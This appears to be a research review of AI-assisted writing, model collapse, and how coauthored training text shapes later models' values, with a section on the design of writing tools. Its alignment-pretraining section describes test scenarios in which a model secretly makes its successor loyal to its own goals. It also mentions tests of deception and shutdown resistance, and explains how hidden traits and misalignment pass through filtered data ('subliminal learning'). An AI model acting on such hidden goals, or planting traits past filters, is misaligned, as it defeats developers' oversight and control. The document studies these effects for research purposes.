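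Automated review helped less with computer code. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports on code models from four families that trained on their own output for five rounds. Some versions of the experiment included a review step, sometimes performed by the model itself. Every model scored lower on two programming tests at the end than at the start. Review affected how far the scores fell, but no method was consistently best. This is discouraging for automated filters for prose, because checking whether a program works is usually easier than judging whether a paragraph is worth keeping.

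Both experiments trained each model on the latest output without accumulating human text, so the declines they measured are probably faster than any on the real web.

### A toy model of variety

A simple calculation can show how a steady supply of human text limits the loss. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Let human text have a variety of 1, and let a share *h* of each new training corpus be human. The rest is assisted text, which keeps a fraction *k* of the previous model's variety. If each model is as varied as its corpus, then:

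new variety = h + (1 − h) × k × previous variety

Variety stops changing when the new and previous values are equal, which happens at:

final variety = h / (1 − (1 − h)k)

The table uses *k* = 0.8, so assisted text loses a fifth of the previous model's variety in each round.

| Human share *h* | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Final variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
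| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0 |

With any steady supply of human text, variety falls mostly early on and then settles above zero. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the eligible pages in the August 2026 crawl contained no AI text, so a corpus built only from that crawl would resemble the first row. Real training sets also include older pages, which would raise their share of human text.

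The result is sensitive to *k*, which nobody has measured for coauthored text. With a human share of 0.25, raising *k* from 0.8 to 0.95 would raise the final variety from 0.63 to 0.87. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) describes an experiment structured much like the toy model. Each round mixes a fixed share of real Wikipedia text with the previous model's output, and the researchers measure variety by counting distinct word sequences. But no person edits or selects the output, so the experiment can't supply a value of *k* for coauthored text.

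The toy model also simplifies a great deal. It reduces variety to one number, although wording can stay varied while ideas converge. It takes a simple average of the sources' variety, although two narrow sources can be quite varied when combined. It assumes that everyone uses the same model, whereas *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that using a range of models reduces the loss. It leaves out anything that people add to assisted text. Most importantly, it fixes the variety of human writing at 1, even though the writers may change.

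### What people add to assisted text

A person who edits an AI draft can add things the model could not have known, such as the name of a librarian or the cost of the bus to the next town. Suppose these additions contribute an amount *a* to the variety of assisted text. The final variety becomes:

final variety = (h + (1 − h)a) / (1 − (1 − h)k)

With *h* = 0.25 and *k* = 0.8, adding 0.1 raises the final variety from 0.63 to 0.81. Adding 0.2 raises it to 1, because people then restore all the variety the tool removes. A large amount of AI-assisted text could therefore do little harm if the people using the tools added enough variety of their own.

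How much of a person's contribution survives depends on when they make it. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes stories written in a chain of human and AI steps. People added original ideas, while AI steps raised creativity ratings but made the stories more alike. When a person planned a story and AI did the later work, most elements of the plan survived, but the stories still lost variety. People who wrote from an AI plan produced less varied stories than those who wrote from a human plan.

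Commenting on a draft also had less effect on variety than rewriting it. Human reviewers could not change the text themselves, and the AI that revised it afterwards largely erased the effect of their comments. This is a reason to be cautious about tools that ask people for instructions but leave the wording to the model.

Editing can also make a text less likely to reach a training set. In Jo and Raghavan's trials, participants rewarded for originality produced more varied texts, but these scored somewhat lower on technical quality. A quality filter might therefore discard some of the texts that would do most to keep a later model's output varied.

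*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) describes what may be the closest thing to coauthored text in research on training data. Its method starts with human text and has a model replace only the words it can easily predict. Keeping the unusual words is meant to preserve the rare features of human writing. Writing tools often remove those features. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, the tool led people to replace specific details about food and festivals with general praise.

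The paper includes a proof that its method prevents collapse, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the proof requires the number of edits to shrink by a fixed proportion every round. In the paper's test with GPT-2, the share of edited words fell only slightly. The proof would apply even less well to a web where people use writing tools more each year.

### How selection narrows what it improves

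People who use writing tools also choose which AI text to keep. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the next model is trained on the output people chose. Their main example is the image generator Midjourney, which shows users four pictures and lets them pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB includes only the enlarged pictures, so anyone who trains a model on it also trains on those users' tastes.

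Ferbach and colleagues proved that if a model trains only on such choices, its output's average score on whatever people prefer rises towards the maximum. The differences in score shrink to zero, because lower-scoring output gradually disappears. The model improves by the standard people used to choose, but it may lose anything that standard doesn't measure or that scores low on it.

A mild preference can quickly take over a model's output. Suppose a writing tool ends the library complaint with "a real loss for the community" half the time and "a shame for the kids" the other half. It draws two endings at random, and when they differ, people pick the "community" ending 60% of the time. If the next model learns only from the chosen endings, the "community" ending will make up 55% of its output, and after ten rounds it will make up 89%. The "kids" ending will have fallen to 11%, even though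 people preferred it in 40% of direct comparisons.

Fresh human text prevents most of this. If half of each training set comes from people who use the two endings equally often, the first ending's share settles at about 55%.

The team also tested their theory on pictures of ten kinds of object and animal. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500 for training, using simulated choices that favored images a separate program could classify confidently. The same standard applied to every kind of image, but some kinds were easier to classify than others, and the mix became more and more uneven. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the ten kinds remained about equally common, and the images still became easier to classify.

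Fluency could have the same effect on text. A model probably writes more smoothly about some topics and in some dialects than others. If writers accept the smoothest suggestions, those topics and dialects would become more common in later training data, even if no writer preferred them. The values a text expresses could shift in the same way.

### When the writers change too

Ferbach and colleagues assumed that people's preferences stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. Without outside data, a kind of output that starts with a large enough advantage takes over completely, because people come to prefer what they see most often. Which kind takes over depends on the starting conditions, and it may not be better than the others in any other way.

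If each round includes enough reference data, the process instead reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point. But the analysis assumes that the reference data never change. An archive from before ChatGPT meets this assumption, but new human writing does not, since the people who write it may have spent years reading and accepting AI suggestions.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who each have a preferred style but give some weight, λ, to the style of a shared AI model. If every writer gives it the same weight, the differences between their styles shrink to 1 − λ of their original size. For example, when λ is 0.2, 80% of the difference remains.

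Retraining the shared model on these authors' texts changes the common style they all move towards, but doesn't shrink the differences between them any further. In this analysis, the differences shrink because people adapt to one model, which would happen even if developers never trained on the resulting text. Models personalised on each author's own writing can preserve more of these differences. However, the analysis covers only style, and it treats the retrained model as an exact average of its authors, so rare features can't disappear by chance as they do in the collapse experiments.

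If the variety of human writing in the toy model falls from 1 to 0.8, the final variety drops from 0.94 to 0.75 when the human share is 0.75, and from 0.63 to 0.5 when the share is 0.25. Better labels or detectors would not reveal this part of the loss, because it would come from pages that people wrote themselves.

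## How training text affects a later model's values

A model's values are the priorities and judgements it shows consistently in its answers and actions, whether or not it has inner experience. A later model could still write varied, accurate text but give different advice from its predecessor on whether to close a library or report a colleague. Training text influences these values. In the clearest experiment so far, adding about 1% specially written text to the training data greatly changed a model's choices. But all of that text was about the behavior the researchers tested, while coauthored web pages cover all kinds of subjects and mostly don't discuss how an AI should act.

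### How researchers measure a model's values

The easiest way to measure a model's values is to give it a survey designed for people. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compares four models' answers to 143 questions from the World Values Survey with those of people in several countries, using the average squared difference between answers. Between pairs of countries, this difference ranged from 0.009 (the US and the UK) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran).

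Mistral differed from Americans by 0.022, about the distance between two Western countries, when it explained its reasoning first and drew each word at random according to its probability. When it always took the most probable word instead, the difference was 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran. Whether a model seems to share American values can therefore depend on a technical setting that many papers don't report.

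A close average match can also be misleading because people's answers to different questions are related. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In the setup that matched Americans best, the relationships among Mistral's answers differed more from the American ones than any two countries' did from each other. The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that models answer opinion questions less consistently than factual ones when researchers rephrase them.

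Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into dilemmas that ask for a choice between actions reflecting different values, such as security, achievement or kindness. They gave these dilemmas and a standard values questionnaire to ten models and 47 people. Rewording the instructions changed the models' questionnaire scores by about 9% on average and their choices in the dilemmas by only 2.5%. The two measures correlated weakly, at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. A change in a model's questionnaire answers is therefore weak evidence that its advice has changed.

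Researchers also test behavior in scenarios where a model could deceive someone or resist being shut down. In many of these tests, they only ask the model which action it would take. A small model can answer even if it couldn't carry out the action, but a safe answer doesn't guarantee safe behavior once the model has real tools.

### Three ways coauthored text could change values

Suppose 100 people post about whether the library should open on Sundays. Some are for it, some against it, and a few suggest that volunteers run it. The table shows three things that could happen if they all wrote with AI.

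| | For | Against | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes alone | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| The average viewpoint changes | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| A minority viewpoint disappears | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The posts carry a trait of the AI model | 45 | 45 | 10 |

If the volunteers' proposal disappears, a survey of average support would not show the change. In the last row, even someone who read every post might not notice a difference, because the opinions are the same. But a model trained on those posts would still pick up some unrelated preference or habit from the model that helped write them.

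The dilemma results suggest that losing minority viewpoints is a more likely problem than a shift in the average. The priorities that the ten models showed across all the dilemmas had a correlation of at least 0.99 for every pair of models, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The average model's priorities also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average person's, so the models ranked priorities much as the average person did, and none resembled an unusual person.

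Some of the variation among people was probably chance, since each person answered only about 110 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000. Everyone also had to choose among actions that two of the models had written. Still, the comparison is a reason to expect more text from current models to make unusual priorities rarer without changing the average much. It is weaker evidence about particular political topics, where editing tests have found that different companies' models tend to push posts in the same direction.

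### Changing what a model reads about AI

In AI research, a model is aligned if it acts as its developers intend. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's alignment depends on how its training text portrays AI. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about menacing machines, which removed about 9% of the main collection. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents written by other models, including imitation news articles, research papers and film plots. One model's extra documents showed AI systems misbehaving, and the other's showed them behaving well.

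The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers kept the other 1,503 scenarios out of the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

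| Training text | Situations the extra documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI, which narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. Surprisingly, the model that had read about misbehaving AI now chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

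The experiment has several weaknesses. Training was too expensive to repeat, so there was only one model of each kind. Each covered scenario had about 2,800 matching documents, which is more like repeated practice than like anything on the web. The improvement on uncovered scenarios makes simple memorisation unlikely, but those questions came from the same field and had the same format.

The filtered model gives the best evidence about the effects of coauthored text, because the researchers only removed existing web text and added nothing written for the test. Its lower scores suggest that ordinary web text about a subject affects how a model behaves on that subject. They don't show that a small change of tone in millions of posts about recipes and libraries would have a similar effect.

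No independent replication seems to have appeared. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the closest later study, also tried to teach a model good values during pretraining. At the end of pretraining, its model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. Both studies found that pretraining text can affect a model's values, but their results differ on when the effect appears and whether post-training weakens or strengthens it.

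### Traits that pass from one model to another

A later model can pick up an earlier model's traits from text that openly displays them. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for an emotional persona called Sydney, and transcripts and articles about it spread across the web. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, told 12 models "You are Sydney" and asked them for fables. Some of the fables repeated nearly identical phrases, as Sydney had, including one by a Claude model released more than two years later. Milička and Bednářová attribute this to Sydney's presence in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the models took on the persona only when asked.

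A trait may also pass from one model to another through text unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment. Cloud's team told a model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behavior spread through numbers in the same way.

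The proposed explanation depends on both models starting training from the same random values, which leads them to develop similar internal connections. If one model's love of owls slightly changes the numbers it writes, training the other model to write those numbers can make it favour owls too. Cloud's team found no transfer between models with different starting values.

Gisler and colleagues tested something much closer to an AI writing tool. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences about topics like microscopes and software updates. They kept only the paraphrases that another model judged faithful and trained a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases. The copy's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no favorite. For elephants and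 wolves the increase was only two or three points, and for owls the increase could have been due to chance.

The dolphin result was almost as strong when the original sentences were hostile to dolphins, such as ones calling them "vicious bullies". A person could therefore approve every word of an AI rewrite that still carries a preference they don't share and can't see.

Later work disagrees about how closely related the models must be for transfer to occur. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the models must share a starting point, and that small changes to the data, such as shuffling the numbers, destroy the signal. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models with different starting points, training data, sizes and designs.

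The effect was usually far weaker between unrelated models. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any untreated student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting points and their training data came in a different order, the share fell to 19%, and the typical increase among those students was 0.8 points. A few gained much more, including one that gained 61 points. This suggests that relatedness strengthens the effect but is not strictly required.

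The effect can be fragile even between copies of one model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they updated the whole model instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on. It also largely disappeared when the instructions during testing differed from those during training. In one setup, a model trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of answers under its usual instructions and in 13% with no instructions, close to its original 9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they updated a whole model, so the dispute over LoRA is unresolved.

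The form of the training data also affects how many examples it takes to pass a trait from a teacher model to a student. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that published demonstrations typically needed tens of thousands. In the paper's own tests, a few hundred were enough when the training data included the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. When the data included only the words, tens of thousands of examples recovered the trait much less fully.

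Hidden transfer through coauthored web text is possible but probably weak. A web page contains only the words, not the model's full probabilities, and it sits among pages by people and by many unrelated models. Few developers train only on text from a close relative of their own model. Hidden transfer is a more serious concern when a company trains a new model on its previous model's output, because the two may be closely related and the company has access to the full probabilities.

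### The lock-in hypothesis

All of these experiments test only how text affects models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* combines a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real ChatGPT use to study the full loop, in which people also adopt what models tell them.

In the mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person makes a noisy observation and consults an AI model, which bases its answer on what everyone believed in the previous round. People treat that answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinion. They count the same evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI model then learns from their inflated confidence.

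Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much confidence survives one trip around the loop:

returning confidence = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ × original confidence

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the model's. Suppose there are 100 people. If both weights are 0.05, a quarter of the original confidence returns, and new observations gradually lead everyone to the truth. If both are 0.2, four times the original confidence returns. Errors from the first few rounds then grow much faster than new observations can correct them, and the group becomes certain of something false. The turning point is when both weights are 0.1.

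The paper calls this a relatively weak condition, but that depends on how the weights change as the group grows. A model that averaged its users' opinions would give each a weight of 1/(N − 1). The number of people would then cancel out, and lock-in would require λ₂ to be greater than 1, so people would have to trust the model more than themselves. The paper acknowledges that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. The mathematics shows that a loop can lock in an error, but not that real users and models meet this condition. It also assumes that there is a correct answer, which may not be true for many questions of value.

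In the simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano each held an opinion taken from Reddit on a subject such as population decline. In each round, they consulted another copy that had read all their opinions and presented itself as an expert. After 200 rounds, their opinions had gathered near one end of the scale on all four topics, even when they had started evenly split. But every participant was the same model, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's leanings. The researchers also told the copies how far to trust the expert, gave them no new facts and never retrained the model.

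The usage data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free website offering access to ChatGPT's models. The researchers analysed about 838,000 conversations by 167,000 people over a year and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in people's messages. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

The researchers then looked for a sudden bend in the trend on the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety bent downward at all three switches. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually, using six versions of the analysis. All six estimated lower variety after an update, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). The paper describes this as early-stage evidence.

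At most, these results show that a model changes what people write, which is half of the loop. The other half is that the new version learned from what earlier users wrote, which the paper assumes but doesn't test. A new version that refused more political questions could produce the same bend without having learned anything from users. The messages are also mainly requests, and someone who stops asking a chatbot about abortion may still hold the same view of it.

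In experiments with writing assistants, people's opinions moved towards the assistant's. Separately, Tice and colleagues showed that training text can change a model's choices. Nobody has followed the same opinions from people into a model and back to people.

### Whether post-training outweighs the web

The best reason to doubt that coauthored pages will change later models' values is that developers shape those values directly after the models train on those pages. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during post-training, using 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics. Most of the change came in the first step, when the models learned to imitate example answers.

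One small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer questions about immigration neutrally after training on the WildChat dataset. Most of this change came in the first 9% of training. When the same model trained on the Alpaca dataset instead, its neutral answers hardly increased, and it became 15 points more likely to support immigration. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers changed little, because both answers in a pair usually expressed the same values.

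Chatbots' habit of talking about themselves also seems to come mainly from post-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in four collections of training text. The phrase never appears in the Pile, an older pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens, and appears about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a newer one. In two post-training collections, it appears 2,600 to 5,000 times per billion tokens.

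The example answers in both WildChat and Alpaca came from earlier models. Bhatia and colleagues think their model learned neutrality from WildChat because GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the answers, tended to avoid taking sides. Post-training may overwrite what a model learned from coauthored pages and also give it an older model's values, a transfer that involves no writing tool or default setting.

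Post-training doesn't erase all the effects of pretraining, since a 25-point gap remained between Tice and colleagues' models. Their safety examples mostly covered harmful requests from users rather than the situations in the test, so a company that trained for those situations would probably narrow the gap. Pretraining text is therefore likely to matter most on subjects a developer hasn't thought to cover in post-training. For example, a company will check its assistant's answers about immigration, but probably not its answers about whether libraries should open on Sundays.

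The effects of post-training could also be mistaken for effects of coauthored text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that models across families and sizes predict human behavior less well after post-training. Before post-training, successive generations of Qwen models became better at predicting human behavior. If a future model expresses fewer viewpoints than an older one, researchers will need to compare both models before post-training to find out whether text from the web caused the difference.

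### Whether a lower human share is harmful

Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI late in training worked almost as well as adding many more throughout. When they added the documents only during a final billion tokens of training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time. Adding about ten times as many throughout training reduced this only to 13.2%. A developer who notices an unwanted shift can therefore probably counter it without retraining the model from scratch.

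Developers must notice a shift before they can correct it. Gisler and colleagues used much stricter filters than those for ordinary web text, but these did not block the preference for dolphins. The researchers suggest recording which model produced a text and testing that model directly. This would work for synthetic data but not for unlabeled web pages.

Text from a well-behaved model may also be better training material than unfiltered web text. Models wrote all the extra documents that reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, so in that experiment the model trained on a smaller share of human text behaved better. But the same method also produced the documents about misbehaving AI. The benefit came from choosing what the documents would say, and nobody makes that choice for the web as a whole.

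Human writing isn't neutral to begin with. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from several training collections and used models to classify their political leaning. In the Pile, a 2020 collection that predates ChatGPT, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 2.6 to 1. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real ratio may be higher. Most documents in every collection had no clear political leaning.

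Ceron and colleagues also compared the training text's positions on eight policy issues with those of the resulting models, and found a correlation of 0.88. This fits the idea that models absorb political views from human text, but with only eight issues and a few models, something else could explain the pattern. Either way, a model trained only on human writing would still have political leanings.

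The share of human-written text is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself. A careful AI draft could improve a training set if it replaces a hostile or one-sided page, but could damage it if it replaces the only page that makes an unusual argument. Human biases are more likely to cancel out than those of current models if the models share most of their priorities, as the dilemmas suggest, because human biases come from millions of people who disagree.

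By a rough calculation, the average effect could be small. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of eligible web pages contained AI text in August 2026. If AI help moved the opinion on each of those pages by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average across all pages would move by only about 0.007. A survey whose results vary greatly with a model's choice of words would be unlikely to detect so small a change.

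The effect could be much larger on a narrow subject. Tice and colleagues' extra documents made up only 1% of the training text, but probably a large share of the text about AI systems facing those choices. If AI tools helped write most of the pages on a minor subject, a later model might learn that subject mainly from text that earlier models helped write. Any harm to the later model's values is therefore more likely to appear on questions that little text covers than in its values overall.

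### An experiment that would trace the whole chain

No study has traced text from a writing tool that was on by default through to the values of a later model. Bhat and colleagues warn that coauthored text could entrench models' biases over time, but they studied only the writing. Tice and colleagues studied only the training, using documents that no user of a writing tool had touched. A publishing platform and a research group could connect the two with an experiment like this:

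1. Randomly assign 20,000 new users to have inline suggestions on or off by default, and let them change the setting. Use an assistant with known leanings on several local issues, and give it a harmless hidden preference, such as a favorite animal.
2. Collect everything that each group publishes, including posts by people who ignored the suggestions or turned them off.
3. Run both sets of posts through the same quality filters, then continue training copies of one existing model on each set, mixed with the same ordinary web text. Repeat this many times with the text in a different order, to see how much the results vary by chance.
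4. Give all the copies identical post-training. Before and after it, measure their average opinions, the range of opinions across repeated answers, and the hidden preference.

If each person wrote ten posts of 200 words, each group would produce 20 million words, or roughly 27 million tokens, a little under 3% of a final training stage of a billion tokens. Tice and colleagues' full training runs took about 20,000 hours each on a high-end chip, so a stage of that length should take about 40 hours. Most of the cost would be recruiting writers and running the platform, and a company that already has the users could largely avoid those expenses.

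To make the results easier to interpret, the researchers could have the assistant rewrite every post from the group without suggestions, then train more copies on the rewrites. This would show how large the effect is when AI has rewritten every post. They could also repeat the training with a model unrelated to the assistant. If the hidden preference appeared only in the related model, later models would be much less likely to inherit traits through ordinary web text.

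Testing the lock-in hypothesis would take a second round. The researchers would use the newly trained models as writing assistants, randomly assign new users to them, and train another generation of models on what those users wrote. If people and models reinforce each other as the hypothesis predicts, the difference between the two lines of models should grow from the first round to the second.

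## Design choices that change how much text people write themselves

The design of a writing tool affects both how often people use it and how much of its text they keep. If the texts on a platform are all about the same length, multiplying the two gives the AI share of the platform's words:

AI share = share of texts written with the tool × share of words in those texts that came from the AI

When a job site made employers pick between two buttons, about 75% chose AI. On another site, where the AI button was optional, freelancers used it for 17% of their applications. Suppose the model supplied 80% of the words in each assisted text. AI would then have written 60% of the words on the first site and about 14% on the second. If a platform supplies 5% of a training corpus, going from the lower share to the higher one would raise the AI share of the whole corpus by about 2.3 percentage points.

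The two rates come from different tasks, so this calculation only illustrates scale and can't predict what would happen if a platform swapped one design for the other. It does suggest that one platform's choice would have little effect on a large corpus. In the earlier toy model, where assisted text keeps 80% of the previous model's variety, raising the human share from 75% to 77.3% would raise final variety by less than 0.01. If platforms supplying half the corpus made the same change, the human share would rise by 23 percentage points.

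How many words people keep can matter as much as how many people use the tool. The table also includes a tool that supplies only 30% of the words in each assisted text.

| | AI supplies 80% of the words | AI supplies 30% of the words |
|---|---|---|
| People use the tool for 75% of texts | 60% | 23% |
| People use the tool for 17% of texts | 14% | 5% |

### Starting with the tool off, or asking first

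Turning a tool off by default is the simplest way to reduce its use, and Microsoft has done this with text predictions. Without a trial, the size of the effect is a guess based on research into other defaults. This default also doesn't change the texts of people who turn the tool on, and some people who would have liked the help never find out that it exists.

A required choice solves the discovery problem because everyone sees both options. But it also offers AI help just when people least want to face a blank page. A platform could ask once, when someone opens an account, instead of before every text. That would separate the decision from the pressure of a particular task, though nobody seems to have tested it.

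### Help only on request

*Who Owns the Text?* recommends tools that suggest text only when the writer asks, and its experiment used one. The 176 participants wrote a business email alone, a project proposal with an "Ask AI" button, and a cover letter with a button for a writing coach named Emma. Each press produced at most one sentence in grey, which the writer could accept or ignore.

AI text still made up about 31% of the average proposal and 28% of the average cover letter, which shows that a request button alone won't keep most AI wording out. These shares are close to the 31% that people took from unrequested inline suggestions in the social media experiment. The similarity doesn't prove that waiting for a request makes no difference, because the tasks and models differed and no group in the newer study received unrequested suggestions.

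Participants also felt less ownership of the assisted texts, by about 1.0 point out of 7 for the proposal and 0.85 for the letter. They found the work easier, by about 0.9 points. Everyone wrote the email alone and the other two texts with assistance, so some of these differences may come from the tasks. For example, a cover letter may feel less personal even when someone writes it alone, because it uses stock expressions of enthusiasm.

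The size of each suggestion seems to matter more than who asks for it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which suggested paragraphs lowered writers' sense of ownership more than suggested sentences did. Welzel and Vincent found that seeing a full AI answer raised vocabulary overlap from 0.104 to 0.128, while seeing a bullet-point outline raised it only from 0.082 to 0.087. Participants always got the full answer for an analytical question and the outline for a creative one, so the difference in tasks could explain part of the gap.

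### Personalisation

Half of the participants in *Who Owns the Text?* got suggestions in their own style. The tool reduced a sample of each person's writing to five traits, such as formality and sentence structure, and passed these to the model. Style matching raised the sense of ownership by 0.43 points, a little under half of the drop caused by AI help. It also raised the AI share of the text by five percentage points, presumably because people more readily accept sentences that sound like their own.

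In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation based on what people had read. Their 46 participants read two opposing articles on a subject such as vaping, highlighted what they thought was important, and then wrote an essay, with AI suggestions available on request. For one group, the AI drew on both articles in full. For the other, it drew only on the passages each person had highlighted, and participants knew this.

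| Average per participant | AI used the full articles | AI used the person's highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the articles highlighted | 5% | 45% |
| Share of AI suggestions accepted | 31% | 49% |
| Length of the essay | 515 words | 415 words |
| Share of the essay left as the AI wrote it | 71% | 92% |
| Sense of ownership, out of 7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

By these averages, people in the first group wrote or revised roughly 150 words of their essays, and people in the second group roughly 30. Qin and colleagues suggest that highlighting had become a way of "feeding the AI" instead of understanding the articles. People who highlighted nearly half of what they read were no longer picking out the important parts.

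The two studies disagree about ownership, probably because they personalised different things. People can feel that a sentence in their own style is theirs, but they may credit an essay assembled from their highlights to whoever assembled it. Both kinds of personalisation increased the amount of AI text. Style matching may reduce convergence by keeping authors sounding different from one another, but it is a poor way to increase the share of text that people write themselves.

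### Letting the person go first

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* compared stories in which people did one job and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. It measured variety as 1 minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt. Stories by people alone scored 0.53 and stories by AI alone scored 0.19.

| The only human job | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning the story | 0.36 |
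| Writing a draft from an AI plan | 0.28 |
| Commenting on AI drafts | 0.21 |
| Revising AI drafts | 0.40 |

When people only planned a story, the model wrote and revised it, so almost none of the words were theirs. These stories were still more varied than the ones people drafted from an AI plan. A tool that first asks for the writer's own points could therefore protect the variety of ideas without changing the share of words people write.

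Human revision at the end protected both, since no AI smoothed the text afterwards. Readers gave those stories the lowest average creativity rating of the four groups, 4.5 out of 7 compared with 5.1 for stories by AI alone, although the difference was not statistically significant. No participant planned and drafted a story before handing it to an AI, which is what a "write first" rule in an email program would require. Participants also worked on strangers' stories, so they had less reason to defend their own sentences.

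Joshi and Vogel tried to get people to write longer prompts by making short ones harder to submit. Their 29 participants prompted a model to write short stories. In one version, anyone submitting fewer than 150 words had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute. In another, they had to move a slider up and down, as many as 225 times for the shortest prompts.

The median prompt grew from 15 words to 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. The median sense of ownership rose from 28 out of 100 to 41 with the button and 48 with the slider. People also reported more effort and frustration, and more than half didn't lengthen their prompt after first encountering the obstacle. Everyone used the ordinary version first, so practice may account for some of these increases. The model wrote the published story in every case, so the extra words people wrote contributed ideas, but the text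 itself was still almost entirely AI-written.

In a follow-up with 30 new people, the tool also suggested questions to consider, such as how the characters' relationship affects the plot. Median prompt length reached about 150 words with both obstacles, but people did not reliably feel more ownership than they did without the questions. Some of those longer prompts presumably contained the AI's ideas in the person's words.

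### Two assistants instead of one

If one assistant pushes everyone's writing in the same direction, two that disagree might do so less. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 people wrote a short argument and a short creative piece, working alone, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. The assistants commented on the draft in messages of up to 50 words. When both were present, they had different jobs. For example, one raised counterarguments while the other checked evidence and organisation.

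The ideas in different people's essays had an average similarity of 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = .033), but the difference between one assistant and two narrowly missed significance (p = .065). Using either one or two assistants raised the essays' scores by about a quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale. GPT-5.2 was both one of the assistants and the grader, but its scores agreed fairly well with human raters' scores on a sample.

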